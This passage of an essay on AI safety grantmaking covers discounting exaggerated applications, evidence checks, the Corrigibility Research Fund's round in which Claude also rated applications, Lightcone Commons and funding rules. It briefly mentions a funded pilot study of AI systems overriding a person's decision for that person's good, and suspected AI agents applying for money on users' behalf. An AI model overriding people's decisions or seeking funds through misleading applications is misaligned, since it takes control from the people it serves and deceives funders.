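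Open Philanthropy staff also try pessimistic inputs. They estimated that a cheaper test for lead in paint would return about 6,500 times its cost, against a bar of about 2,000, and the estimate stayed above the bar when they changed any one input to its pessimistic value. But an applicant or an enthusiastic grantmaker may be too hopeful about several inputs at once. The pessimistic values for the share of countries that adopt the test and the share of credit due to its developers are each half the original estimate, and using both would lower the return to about 1,600, below the bar. The staff also consider factors such as a grantee's leadership and track record.

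### Comparing instead of calculating

An evaluator can avoid most of the arithmetic by comparing an application with a past grant that was only just worth making. If that grant was $15,000 and the proposed benchmark costs three times as much, the evaluator asks whether three more such grants would do more good than the benchmark. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said they made this kind of comparison more often than they did calculations, and another guessed that the fund's managers did explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants.

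Comparisons work best between similar projects. If both grants are for interpretability tools, the evaluator doesn't need to know how much interpretability matters for human survival, because the answer affects both equally. But people tend to remember an old grant by what it achieved and to know a new one only by what the applicant promises. Comparing the two favours the new project by however much the applicant has exaggerated, so it is fairer to compare the applicant's promises with what the old grantee promised.

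Comparison also doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. titotal points out that the curse affects any ranking that contains errors, and that ranking by gut feeling instead of calculation may make it worse.

### Who should calculate

Stein-Perlman calculates whatever he can but thinks most people are right not to. In a later post, *My cost effectiveness unit*, he gives an example of such a calculation, using some placeholder figures. He supposes that a $50 million political fund for AI safety would be worth 0.1% as much as the US government handling AI safety very well forever, and that such handling would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points. He puts that chance at 40%, so each point removed raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 61% and makes the future about 1.67% better in expectation. The fund is therefore worth 0.1% × 30 × 1.67%, or 0.05% of the future's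 value. His unit is 1% of the future's value for $5 billion, so the fund is five times as cost-effective.

The result depends entirely on numbers like the 0.1%. An estimate of 0.01% would give half a unit and an estimate of 1% would give fifty, and an outsider would probably struggle to show that either was wrong.

*My cost effectiveness unit* also explains how such doubts accumulate. Suppose an estimate is the product of four independent inputs, each with a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. The estimate then has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.7. If one project looks 2.1 times as good as another on such estimates, there is a 75% chance that it is better. For someone whose inputs each have a 50% chance of being within a factor of three, the project would have to look 22 times as good for the same 75% chance.

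This is a good reason for different people to use different methods. In the worked discount above, an evaluator whose inputs are as accurate as Stein-Perlman believes his are could give a calculation a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.31. His inputs may not be that accurate. He believes he is good at estimating them in many cases but doesn't try to prove it, and he says he can't publish the judgements that convert intermediate goals into value for the future.

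A commenter on the post recalls an experiment that also supports Stein-Perlman's low opinion of other people's numbers. Nuño Sempere asked six people to value pieces of research by comparing them in pairs. Their preferences were inconsistent, and they disagreed widely with one another. But the same commenter found Stein-Perlman's approach least convincing for comparing very different kinds of work, which is where Stein-Perlman thinks it helps most.

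For a $45,000 benchmark, comparing it with similar grants is probably enough. A calculation is more useful for measurable parts, such as how often projects finish on time. It can also show which inputs the decision depends on, such as the benchmark's counterfactual share.

### What too much scepticism costs

A funder can lose more by rejecting an excellent project than by paying for a poor one. In Stein-Perlman's comparison, moving $1 million from a project at the funder's bar to one worth ten times the bar gains $9 million in value, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project worth half the bar saves only $500,000. A discount that makes the funder miss one such excellent project therefore loses as much value as eighteen of the poor grants.

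He concludes that grantmakers should be "somewhat muggable", or willing to risk being deceived, because otherwise they will miss some great opportunities. But he warns that an easily fooled funder attracts people who want to exploit it. He would give up a little value to avoid that, for example by not rewarding people who delay a request until it is urgent.

A commenter on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* compared funding AI safety to investing in very young companies, where one huge success pays for 99 failures. Another replied that an investor can lose only the money, whereas a bad grant can do harm. The first commenter then gave two cases. If one project in a hundred is worth 1,000, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them gains 600. If two are worth 1,000 each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, it loses 1,000. The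 commenter thought the first case was closer to the truth, but nobody in the exchange had data. An evaluator can still consider which case a particular project resembles. A benchmark that nobody uses does little harm, so it needs less caution than a campaign that could turn politicians against AI safety.

A prior based on ordinary projects works worst for unusual ones. In the worked example, a claim of ten times the bar led to a mean of 1.27. If the real values in the project's group have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same claim leads to a mean of 3.5. Putting an unusual project in the wrong group can therefore cause a bigger error than misjudging how much the applicant exaggerates. Applicants prefer the group that makes them look exceptional, so the evaluator shouldn't let them choose it without argument.

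Applicants who underrate their own work get discounted twice. If someone has good evidence that a project is worth four times the bar but modestly writes 1.6, the evaluator's correction for exaggeration that never happened brings the mean down to 0.72. Others never apply. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Van Nostrand writes that after the urge to inflate her claims she wants to quit, "because lying is bad but listing my true beliefs feels untenable". A funder never sees these abandoned applications, so it cannot tell from its own records how many good projects its scepticism has deterred.

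## Checking claims against other evidence

An evaluator can test some of the facts in the revised application with a few emails, though not the estimate that the benchmark has a 45% chance of success. The group at the other university can say whether it ran the pilot, and the second funder can confirm that it has the same proposal. The researcher reports that five of twelve similar projects delivered on time, and the evaluator can look some of them up. If the researcher had misreported three of the twelve, an evaluator who checked two at random would have a 45% chance of catching at least one error, and one who checked four would have a 75% chance.

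Most of the evidence that funders use besides the application itself falls under these headings.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Whether the applicant finishes work, and how good it is | Whether the new project is worth doing | Newcomers |
| References | Bad conduct, false claims of novelty | Faults the referee doesn't see or won't mention | People without contacts in the field |
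| Earlier rejections | Problems that another funder found | Whether that funder was right | Applicants with unusual ideas |
| Interview | Shallow knowledge, reactions to criticism | Sincere overconfidence | Nervous speakers, people less fluent in English |
| Questions about the work | Whether the applicant understands the proposal | Whether the work matters | Outsiders who don't know the evaluator's favourite papers |
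| Small first grant | Whether the applicant delivers | Benefits that take years to appear | People who can't leave a job for a few weeks' pay |

### The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round

One evaluator has described in detail how he used most of these checks. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for research on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from people and help them find its flaws. He had long worked on AI alignment but had never made grants. By the 23 August 2026 deadline, he had over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million, and he could give away at most $150,000.

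*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* calls adverse selection "a primary enemy". The evaluator assumed that most applicants would write to persuade him and that many would "outright lie", a more pessimistic expectation than Hazell's. After reading every application, he judged about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. He mentions some obvious scammers but doesn't say how many lies he found, so the round can't show how common lying is.

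He was particularly wary of people who pretended to know his work. He has written about CAST, the idea of training an AI system to have corrigibility as its only goal. When applicants who seemed unlikely to read the field's online forums cited it, he suspected an AI agent had told them what to say. In his experience, most real alignment researchers admit they have only skimmed CAST and move on to their own ideas.

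Other warning signs were text that an AI model had obviously written and impressive but uninformative counts, such as a number of test runs with "zero failures". He was most excited by proposals that didn't resemble many others. A small request also counted in an applicant's favour, because it would leave more money for other projects.

The manager thought he could often learn more from who an applicant was than from what they wrote, because someone with a record of good alignment work is much less likely to be a fraud. He admitted that this creates a "streetlamp effect", in which well-known people get too much money and the field becomes insular, even though supporting junior people and outsiders often does more good. His ideal applicant was an outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before he announced the fund, and so could not have faked that interest to get its money.

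He spent the most time on applications that might be either very promising or a trick. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch Zhang (2022) gives similar advice from the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang thinks a long investigation is worthwhile only if a project could be either very good or very harmful and more work could show which. He writes that most borderline applications are just mediocre.

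### A second opinion from Claude

The manager also had Anthropic's AI model Claude assess 93 of the applications, each in a separate session. Claude worked from a draft of his criteria and researched each applicant's background. He and Claude gave the same rating, out of three possible, in 73% of cases. In 21%, one of them rated the application at least promising and the other did not.

He then reviewed these disagreements. Most often, in about 13% of all applications, he changed his rating to match the model's. In another 4%, the model changed its rating after he added notes to his criteria and reran the assessment. He overruled the model in the three remaining cases. He changed his own ratings from "promising" to "not promising" about twice as often as the reverse.

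He points out that labeling every application "Not Promising" would have matched his judgments more often than Claude did. That approach would have been right about 75% of the time, but it would never have found a good application. On the simpler question of whether an application was promising at all, Claude agreed with him 79% of the time, compared with about 64% if it had picked the same share of applications at random.

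But Claude was not an independent judge, because it used his criteria and could sometimes see his replies to applicants, though most of those were noncommittal. His changes of mind also don't show that Claude was right, because nobody knows yet how the funded projects will turn out, and the unfunded ones may never happen.

Claude was often impressed when an applicant's claims about their software matched code it could download and run. The manager writes that false claims about software are not the kind of fraud he worries about. An applicant can describe working software accurately and still exaggerate its relevance to corrigibility.

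He overruled Claude in three cases. In two of them, Claude had rated academics as promising, but he found their references to his work superficial. Their applications also seemed AI-written to him, and an AI detector flagged them as such, but this hardly affected Claude's assessment. An outsider can't tell whether he or Claude judged these applicants better. All this checking took him about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and he did other work at the same time.

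Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which decision-makers saw AI reports on proposals only after the normal review, just before settling the shortlist. On borderline proposals, the reports included points that reviewers had missed, and staff later used them to help choose outside experts and questions for interviews. Using AI reports this way is fairly safe because a person follows up each point before it affects a decision.

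### When anyone can produce a polished application

A clear, well-organised proposal used to be some evidence of effort and understanding, because it took days to write. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes producing a nearly finished application in two hours. They gave an AI writing tool the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of an old proposal that had failed, then added about twenty prompts. The AI draft was confident and easy to read. The original had got bogged down in "what ifs", which may have been the most useful part for a funder that wants honest estimates.

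Funders are getting more applications, and the applications are more polished. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected figures from twelve research funders for a 2026 *Nature* article. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The 2022–2025 increase ranged from 14% for a British postdoctoral fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

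*Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the share of applications below the quality threshold also fell, from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Rees and Wilsdon say that nobody can yet pinpoint how much of this is due to AI. The comparison starts four years before ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have other causes. A funder that can reject only 5% of applications for poor quality has to choose among the rest on other grounds.

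The best evidence of how readers respond comes from job applications. In April 2023, the online job market Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that writes a cover letter for a job with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million letters from before and after the launch. Before the launch, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from the employer. This correlation fell by 52% afterward.

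The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Applicants who write carefully therefore get less credit for it once others can produce the same effect without the effort. Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers.

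Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in the number of jobs completed, but those totals could stay the same even if employers picked worse candidates.

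Polished writing may still help at some science funders. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, estimated how much AI had contributed to proposals from two American universities from patterns in their wording. Among proposals by the same researchers, those with more AI involvement were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. At the NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. The study found no such link at the National Science Foundation. It can't show that AI caused the difference, because researchers may use it more on some kinds of proposal than on others.

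The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, by contrast, counts obvious AI writing against an applicant. He accepts that some people use AI because their English is weak or they are busy with research, but he thinks it more often means that the applicant lacks motivation or skill, or has told an AI agent to get money. He regrets that this hurts brilliant outsiders who can't write a compelling application, but sees no way to avoid it. He doesn't object to AI help that reads like an expert's own writing, so in practice he penalises people who use these tools badly, and a skilled exaggerator can avoid the penalty.

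One applicant, a physician, marked the parts of his application that came from conversations with AI models and pointed out possible reasons not to fund him. The manager praised this openness and gave him a grant, though the request was for only $1,500.

Rees and Wilsdon consider bans on AI writing impossible to enforce. They want funders to give more weight to research teams and their previous work, and less to written proposals. They also warn that this could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

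### What a track record can show

AI safety funders already give a lot of weight to who is applying. According to Zhang, when the Long-Term Future Fund rejected a project it had seriously considered, the usual reason was doubt that these applicants could do it well.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine disguised borderline cases, one of which is similar to the running example. That application was for $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models. According to the description, the team had already published papers, built evaluation tools and produced more than 25,000 test cases for public benchmarks. The other eight also describe a plan, then the applicant's past work. None gives a probability of success or an estimated effect on existential risk.

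This suggests that the managers based their decisions more on past work than on applicants' forecasts. But they wrote the descriptions for donors and may have left the forecasts out, and they didn't say which cases they had accepted. Also, many of the achievements are counts, like the ones that made the corrigibility fund's manager suspicious. An evaluator can confirm in a few minutes that 25,000 test cases exist without learning whether anyone found them useful.

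An earlier list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), shows more about priorities because it sorts hypothetical grants by how much money the fund would need to raise in six months before it would pay for them.

| Invented case | Money the fund would need |
|---|---|
| $55,000 for a highly recommended PhD graduate to study how advanced models fail | $100,000 |
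| $85,000 for a PhD graduate whose earlier grant had no substantial results | $7.5 million |
| $2,000 for a student to present a paper at a prestigious conference | $10 million |

The student's paper was about AI alignment, and the conference had presumably accepted it on merit, but the managers didn't think the research would have much impact. They evidently treated quality and importance as separate questions. The cases differ in topic and cost as well as in the applicant's record, so we can't tell from the list how much an unsuccessful earlier grant counts by itself.

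Past work is also hard to value. In *Austin's Scores*, an evaluator who assigned dollar values to forecasting projects could imagine changing any of those values by a factor of two. He also felt that the money and time people had spent influenced him more than what they had achieved. An evaluator with the same habit would overrate applicants who had received large grants before.

The difficulty for newcomers is getting a first success. Even for *grantmaking.ai* (2026), a round of $5,000 to $50,000 grants open to individuals, Manifund wants "prior accomplishments" to justify exploratory work.

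### References and other funders' doubts

A referee can catch exaggerations that a generalist would miss. In 2023 Zhang published anonymised accounts of projects that one funder had turned down. In one, an academic proposed a promising-sounding line of safety research, presented as new, in a field that none of the fund's managers knew. Zhang asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that researchers there commonly did this kind of work.

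Endorsements can also mislead. Another application in the collection had endorsements from several people in the community, but the managers couldn't tell, even after careful reading and discussion, how the project differed from ordinary work on making AI more capable. The fund's 2023 list includes young researchers whose well-known mentors were excited about a project the managers found unexciting. Mentors may know the work best, but they also want their students to succeed.

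The evaluator who knows an applicant best may also have a conflict of interest. At first Zhang stepped aside even for small conflicts, but he found that this could leave the decision to colleagues who knew less. He later decided to step aside always for romantic partners, very probably for people he worked or lived with, and probably for close friends. In other cases he disclosed the connection and took part. Favouritism is not a risk when an applicant has no such connections, but fewer people can then correct a wrong first impression.

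Earlier funders often know things that an application leaves out. In one of Zhang's cases, another grantmaker had serious concerns about a project leader's professional competence in a sensitive field. In others, the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for earlier research and received either no results and no explanation, or results too mediocre to justify more money. Some private donors paid for projects because they were confident the fund would do so and thought they could act faster, but in several of those cases the fund had already rejected them.

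Zhang also explains why funders seldom publish their reasons. Some of the information is confidential, and writing it up takes time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. A published verdict could lead other funders to copy one person's judgement. Good applicants might also avoid a fund that circulates criticism of them.

Private exchanges avoid only some of these problems. One reader objected that a single scientist's or acquaintance's opinion shouldn't spread among funders without the applicant being able to respond. The reader thought funders should publicize serious misconduct, such as faked data, and otherwise mostly judge for themselves. One of Zhang's own cases supports this caution. He had a few worries about an applicant's history, but another funder backed the project before he could investigate, and as far as he can tell, none of his worries came true. If he had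 shared them sooner, the project might have received no funding.

The lack of a grant from a particular funder is weaker evidence against an applicant than a refusal. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues, 2023), Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She advised against inferring much from the lack of a grant from Open Philanthropy because its staff were so short of time. Refusals can also be mistaken. One of the people behind the prediction-market site Manifold recalls that Scott Alexander gave it a grant when it looked "pretty sketchy", and that two other programmes turned it down.

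*Lightcone Commons* makes some of this information easier to get because evaluators can share their assessments with all participating funders. No funder can veto another's grant, so a shared warning doesn't automatically end a project's chances. An evaluator who sees a warning should still check the evidence behind it.

### Interviews and questions about the work

The corrigibility fund's manager held video calls with a handful of finalists he was unsure about. A call lets an evaluator follow up a vague answer at once, which can expose an applicant who doesn't understand the proposal. But it also gives confident speakers an advantage, as in the Munich experiment, so it can favour an applicant who sincerely overrates the proposal.

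Asking about details reduces this problem because people can't answer such questions with confidence alone. The manager asks people who claim to know his writing when and why they read it, and which questions it left unanswered. An evaluator of the benchmark could ask which tool did worst in the pilot, whether that was a surprise, and which tests the researcher threw out. Someone who ran the pilot can answer immediately. These questions work best in conversation, since an applicant who receives them on a written form can have an AI model answer them.

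The answers show that the researcher knows the benchmark, but not that anyone else needs it. Questions about a particular body of writing also favour people who share the evaluator's interests. Someone from another field may have a good idea about corrigibility without having heard of CAST.

The manager also learned from how applicants responded to criticism. He thought one pair's first proposal was marginal, but after he pushed them to engage more with the concept, they returned with a very promising one. Several other winners came back with better ideas after he discouraged their early proposals. A revision like this is good evidence that someone can learn, but it partly reflects the evaluator's own ideas, so he may like it more than another funder would.

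Such exchanges depend on access to the grantmaker. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, the manager cites earlier work he knew or his own contact with the applicants among his reasons for nearly all the awards. Two of the eight grantees had first written to him after he appeared on a podcast, and he had followed their thinking for months. A stranger who sent an equally good proposal on the last day would have had much less chance to impress him.

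### Small first grants

The most direct test of whether someone can deliver is to pay for a small piece of the work. The eight corrigibility grants totaled $132,000 and ranged from $1,500 to $35,000. The smallest funded the physician's pilot study of cases in which an AI system overrides a person's decision for that person's own good. The manager was not especially interested in the topic and saw the grant mostly as a bet that the physician would develop his skills and do more safety work.

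Lightcone Commons lets funders give selected people a budget for grants to make immediately. If a later round supports the same project, that round's money first repays the budget. An early grantmaker can therefore take a risk on a newcomer and get the money back if others are convinced.

For the benchmark, a funder could pay $22,500 for the first three months and the rest only if the researcher publishes the first 80 tests on time. The chance of that is 70%, so the funder would spend $38,250 on average instead of $45,000. This wouldn't stop any benchmark that would have been finished on time, because the researcher can't meet the deadline without those tests. The price per unit would fall from $400,000 to $340,000.

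The saving shifts risk to the researcher, who would have turned down a software job for a project with a 30% chance of ending after three months. Outside teams also can't use the benchmark until it is finished, so even if the first instalment were on time, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether they will use it.

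## Designing forms and funding rules that reward honest answers

A funder can decide, before anyone applies, to pay for half of the benchmark first. Funders also choose the questions on the form, how evaluators turn the answers into decisions, and what happens once the money is spent. Each choice affects how much an applicant gains by exaggerating.

### Rewriting the impact question

Lightspeed Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund both asked applicants what impact their project would have "on the world". Van Nostrand, who felt that this question pushed her to exaggerate, proposed several replacements in *Grant applications and grand narratives*. The benchmark researcher might answer them like this.

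| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What impact will your project have on the world? (original) | Safety teams will use the benchmark to learn which interpretability tools they can trust, which will make advanced AI safer. |
| Why do you want to do this? Separately, how would it reduce existential risk? | I use these tools at work and can't tell which ones to trust. Common tests might get people to drop the bad ones, but I can't say how much that would reduce the risk. |
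| What are your 5th, 50th and 99th percentile outcomes? | 5th: I never finish. 50th: I publish, perhaps late, and no outside group uses the tests. 99th: most of the field adopts them. |
| How does it compare with a project we have funded? | You paid for a benchmark by a larger team. I expect fewer outside users than it had. |
| Who else can explain why it matters? | The group that ran the pilot wants the full version and will take your call. |

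The percentile answer is the least flattering. The researcher has a 75% chance of publishing the benchmark no more than six months late, and thinks an outside group is 50% likely to use it if it's published. If lateness doesn't affect use, the chance of outside use is 37.5%, so the median outcome is that no outside group uses it. An applicant can state the 75% and 50% figures without noticing this.

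Van Nostrand wanted applicants to give percentiles for their projects' outcomes, so that they would describe their dreams as well as results a funder could hold them to. One commenter had already listed some percentiles on an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another liked the idea but thought many people outside effective altruism would find it hard to understand. A funder can check the medians across a group of grants, since about half of the projects should do at least as well as their stated median. It can't check the 99th percentiles, because even with forty grants it should expect fewer than one project to reach that level. Applicants would have the most reason to inflate their 99th percentiles, because funders that hope for rare successes care most about them.

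Van Nostrand also proposed asking applicants "why do you want to do this?", but worried that people would invent a story about how deeply they valued the project for its own sake. As an alternative, she suggested that funders list goals they already value, such as making researchers who work on existential risk more productive. Applicants would then only have to show that their project served one of those goals, though she expected some to exploit loose wording and pursue a poor version of a good goal.

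Comparisons with funded projects have a different weakness, because a funder may have supported a project without thinking it straightforwardly useful. Van Nostrand suggested that funders publish examples with a percentile for each, and invent the low-ranking ones to avoid embarrassing real grantees. Vouching is easy to abuse because supporters lose nothing by praising every friend who asks, so the funder could ask them to rank all the projects they vouch for.

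Some readers doubted new wording would help much. One wrote that "there's always a goal", so applicants will exaggerate how well they serve whatever goal the funder names. This commenter would keep the question but tell applicants they don't need a grand narrative, because the funder may see one they have missed. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who replied to the post thought an open call was the wrong way to reach people who do useful work for other reasons. He preferred to publish narrow requests for proposals or approach people directly. The former Arnold Ventures grantmaker had worked much like this, choosing an issue and then finding talented people who were already working on it and mainly lacked money. With this approach, the funder makes the case for relevance, so applicants have less to exaggerate, but good ideas the funder hasn't had are missed.

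No funder appears to have tested these wordings against one another. One with several hundred applicants could give half of them the old question and half a new one, then compare their claims with the results. A reasonable candidate would be:

> What will exist at the end of the grant that doesn't exist now, and how could we check? Describe a middling outcome and a one-in-a-hundred outcome. If someone outside your team wants the result, tell us who. You may leave it to us to estimate the result's effect on existential risk.

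### What longer forms cost

More questions can make claims easier to check, but answering them takes time from research. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of work and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together, they spend more working days on applications than the winner gets for research. A six-month grant supports about 125 working days. By the same reasoning, if thirteen people apply for each grant, as in the Alignment Project's first round, their applications use up that much time when each takes more than nine days. Some of that time goes into planning that would be useful anyway.

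A two-stage process saves some of this effort. UK AISI asked only the 101 shortlisted applicants for full applications, so roughly 700 others did not have to write one. A funder could ask for percentiles and base rates only at the second stage, though it would then have to shortlist applicants based on less careful claims.

Van Nostrand thinks questions about expansion do more than the impact question to push projects beyond their natural size. She accepts that it is often important to know what an organisation would do with more money, and suggests separate forms for large organisations and for individuals with narrow projects. The benchmark researcher could then describe only the $45,000 version of the project.

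### How Lightcone Commons ranks projects

The process Habryka describes in *Lightcone Commons* relies on few questions and a lot of argument among evaluators. Applicants can keep editing their answers to the open questions after submitting them. The platform's staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars and run it through an AI-text detector. Evaluators, including Van Nostrand, then list projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder.

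Suppose an evaluator ranks the benchmark fourth, behind three projects that cost $300,000 in total, and no other evaluator wants any of the four. The benchmark gets nothing if a funder sends $200,000 through this evaluator, but gets its full $45,000 if the funder sends $345,000. Funders can simulate these results before committing any money, and they choose how much to give and which evaluators to follow as the last step.

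Ranking forces evaluators to choose between projects, because they can call forty excellent but can rank only one first. By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see each evaluator's ranking. The platform encourages but doesn't require evaluators to explain their rankings and debate one another, sometimes in recorded conversations. In later rounds, evaluators will also see what earlier evaluators wrote about an applicant, unless they limited who could read it. This gives applicants who plan to apply again more reason to be accurate.

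Evaluators, like funders, could still rank a popular project low and leave others to fund it. In a conversation published by Chen, Habryka said that funders should move last partly so they can catch this. A funder who had planned to give $2 million can cut the amount to $200,000 or withdraw after seeing poor reasoning. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was about to serve as an evaluator, thinks that people can game the process somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice.

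Mowshowitz had also just evaluated more than 200 applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects its evaluators to spend about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application, even without meetings. He often spent much longer and still thought the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip fields they don't know. Specialists are more likely to spot an exaggeration, but a project may then be read by only a few evaluators, or only by the one who likes it.

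Being able to edit an application after submitting it helps honest applicants. They can correct an estimate when the evidence changes, and they don't have to defend every claim in advance in case nobody asks a follow-up question. But someone who claims that the work depends entirely on the grant can also use edits to soften that claim once an evaluator objects. A funder that wants to check forecasts later should save the figures it relied on.

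The open questions make overclaiming easier in one respect, because they don't ask for a probability of success or for what would happen without the grant. A careful applicant who volunteers a 45% chance of success is then at a disadvantage against applicants who give no figure. Asking everyone for both estimates would remove that disadvantage.

A commenter on the announcement asked whether the staff's star ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. Evaluators who see the ratings first might defer to them without noticing, so the platform could hide the ratings until an evaluator has made an initial judgement.

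The platform's website, *Lightcone Commons*, reports that funders have settled the first round's grants, and it links to a report on what they funded. The list of grants can show what evaluators favoured. The projects have only just begun, so it is too early to tell whether the process picked better projects or rewarded more accurate applications.

### What a 2% fee rewards

For the $45,000 benchmark, the evaluator's 2% fee would be $900 and the platform's 3% fee would be $1,350. Funders pay both on top of the $45,000. An evaluator who directed $1 million would earn $20,000. Habryka estimates that the first round takes at least 60 to 80 hours, so the evaluator would earn $250 to $333 an hour, or less if the work takes longer.

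An evaluator's fee depends on the total that funders allocate, so adding a weak project to the list raises the fee only if funders then allocate more. Suppose an evaluator believes that nothing beyond the first $500,000 is worth funding. The evaluator would earn $10,000 by saying so and $40,000 by persuading a funder that the list stays good up to $2 million. Evaluators therefore have much the same reason to exaggerate to funders as applicants have to exaggerate to evaluators.

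The fee also favours large grants. An evaluator earns $9,000 for recommending one grant of $450,000 or ten of $45,000, but has to investigate ten projects in the second case. Habryka himself writes that many of the most effective grants are small.

Funders have some protection, because they can read the evaluator's reasoning and follow a different evaluator in the next round. They could also pay the evaluator by the hour, or pay a fixed fee for each application examined, including rejected ones. Hourly pay would reward slow work, and a fee per application would reward superficial work, but neither would depend on how much the evaluator recommended spending.

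### Written criteria or informal judgement

Rejected applicants complain that AI safety funders use no formal scoring criteria and explain their refusals only vaguely. Public programmes often use a rubric, a written list that gives each criterion a number of points and describes what earns them. With a rubric, an evaluator who wants to favour a friend's project has to misstate whether it meets a criterion, which most people would find harder than following a hunch. Applicants can also see what the funder wants before they spend weeks on a proposal.

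The main objection to rubrics is that people will chase points. If a funder scores a campaign group by its number of meetings with politicians, the group can arrange hundreds of useless ones. Supporters answer that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score if it explains why in writing.

Lightcone Commons doesn't require a rubric because Habryka wants evaluators to work in their own way. According to its website, there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that are hard to fake. Informal judgement can also help unusual projects. Averaging several evaluators' scores favours a project that nobody minds over one that a single evaluator thinks is superb. On Lightcone Commons, that evaluator can put their favourite first.

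In his conversation with Chen, Habryka went further and doubted that grantmaking should be a specialised profession, because full-time grantmakers lose first-hand experience of the work they judge. His argument supports using practitioners as evaluators, but practitioners could use written criteria too.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already applies a checklist to its evaluators' notes. According to a comment on the Lightcone Commons announcement by someone involved in the fund's process, an AI tool suggests improvements based on seven features of notes that proved useful in the past, and the fund treats these suggestions as a nudge. Funders who worry that applicants will tailor their answers to the scoring criteria could start with a similar checklist for evaluators' reasoning.

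A rubric for applications could reward evidence instead of the size of the claim. For outside use of the benchmark, it might give no points for "safety teams will use it", one point for naming a group that says it will, two for evidence of how much similar benchmarks have been used, and three if an outside group has already run a version. The first draft would get no points and the honest revision would get three. Applicants could still game the rubric by asking a friendly laboratory to run the pilot for an afternoon, but an evaluator can find that out. The scale would work badly for claims about effects on human survival, because nobody has evidence that would earn the top score.

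### Keeping score of applicants' forecasts

Scoring applicants' forecasts won't by itself prevent inflation when those forecasts decide who gets the money, but a record of scores over several grants helps the next evaluator. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have published such records for their own staff, but no AI safety funder appears to have published one for its applicants.

Applicants can improve their forecasting record by making easy predictions, such as giving a 99% chance that they will publish a blog post. The funder can prevent this by having an outsider forecast the same event and comparing the two scores. The outsider would also give the blog post a 99% chance, so the applicant would gain nothing by predicting it.

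The benchmark is the 42% forecast an outsider would make knowing only that five of twelve similar projects delivered on time. If the true chance is 45%, the expected score is 0.2484 for the outsider, 0.2475 for the honest researcher and 0.37 for the first draft. Scoring against this benchmark penalises the draft but hardly rewards the researcher for being three points more accurate than the outsider.

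AI systems might provide cheap outside forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* mentions Cassi, a British startup whose forecaster ranks first among AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The company says it already sells conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. A funder could request one forecast of the benchmark's chances with the grant and another without it. Comparing the two would give an independent estimate of how much the work depends on the grant.

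However, only one of the two forecasts could be scored. A forecaster may also find little public information about an unknown researcher, and if it relied on the application instead, it could repeat the applicant's exaggerations.

### Paying at milestones

Splitting the $45,000 in half gives the researcher a reason to propose an easier milestone than publishing the first 80 tests. The researcher has a 70% chance of publishing those tests on time, but might have a 98% chance with a design document. If the funder accepts the document as the milestone instead, the researcher's expected payment rises by $6,300.

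The funder would also learn very little from the document. Publishing it raises the forecast chance of finishing on time only from 45% to 46%, while publishing the 80 tests raises it to 64%. A funder should therefore ask how much a milestone would change the forecast, and choose one from the hard part of the work. The researcher could still write the 80 easiest tests first, so the agreement should specify which kinds of tests count.

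The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme combines staged payment with a contest. According to Bak-Coleman, the US National Science Foundation has put $17.25 million into it, alongside money from the technology industry. Eight teams get $250,000 each for six months and then compete for a $10 million round of multi-year funding. Bak-Coleman thinks the programme, which includes a "Demo Day", resembles a startup accelerator.

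His criticism concerns the design and is not evidence about outcomes, but the size of the later funding supports it. When teams are competing for forty times their first grant, they gain a great deal from looking promising after six months, and a project that needs two years to show results is at a disadvantage. For the benchmark, a fixed milestone would be better than a contest because the second payment would not depend on how impressive other projects looked.

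### Paying after results

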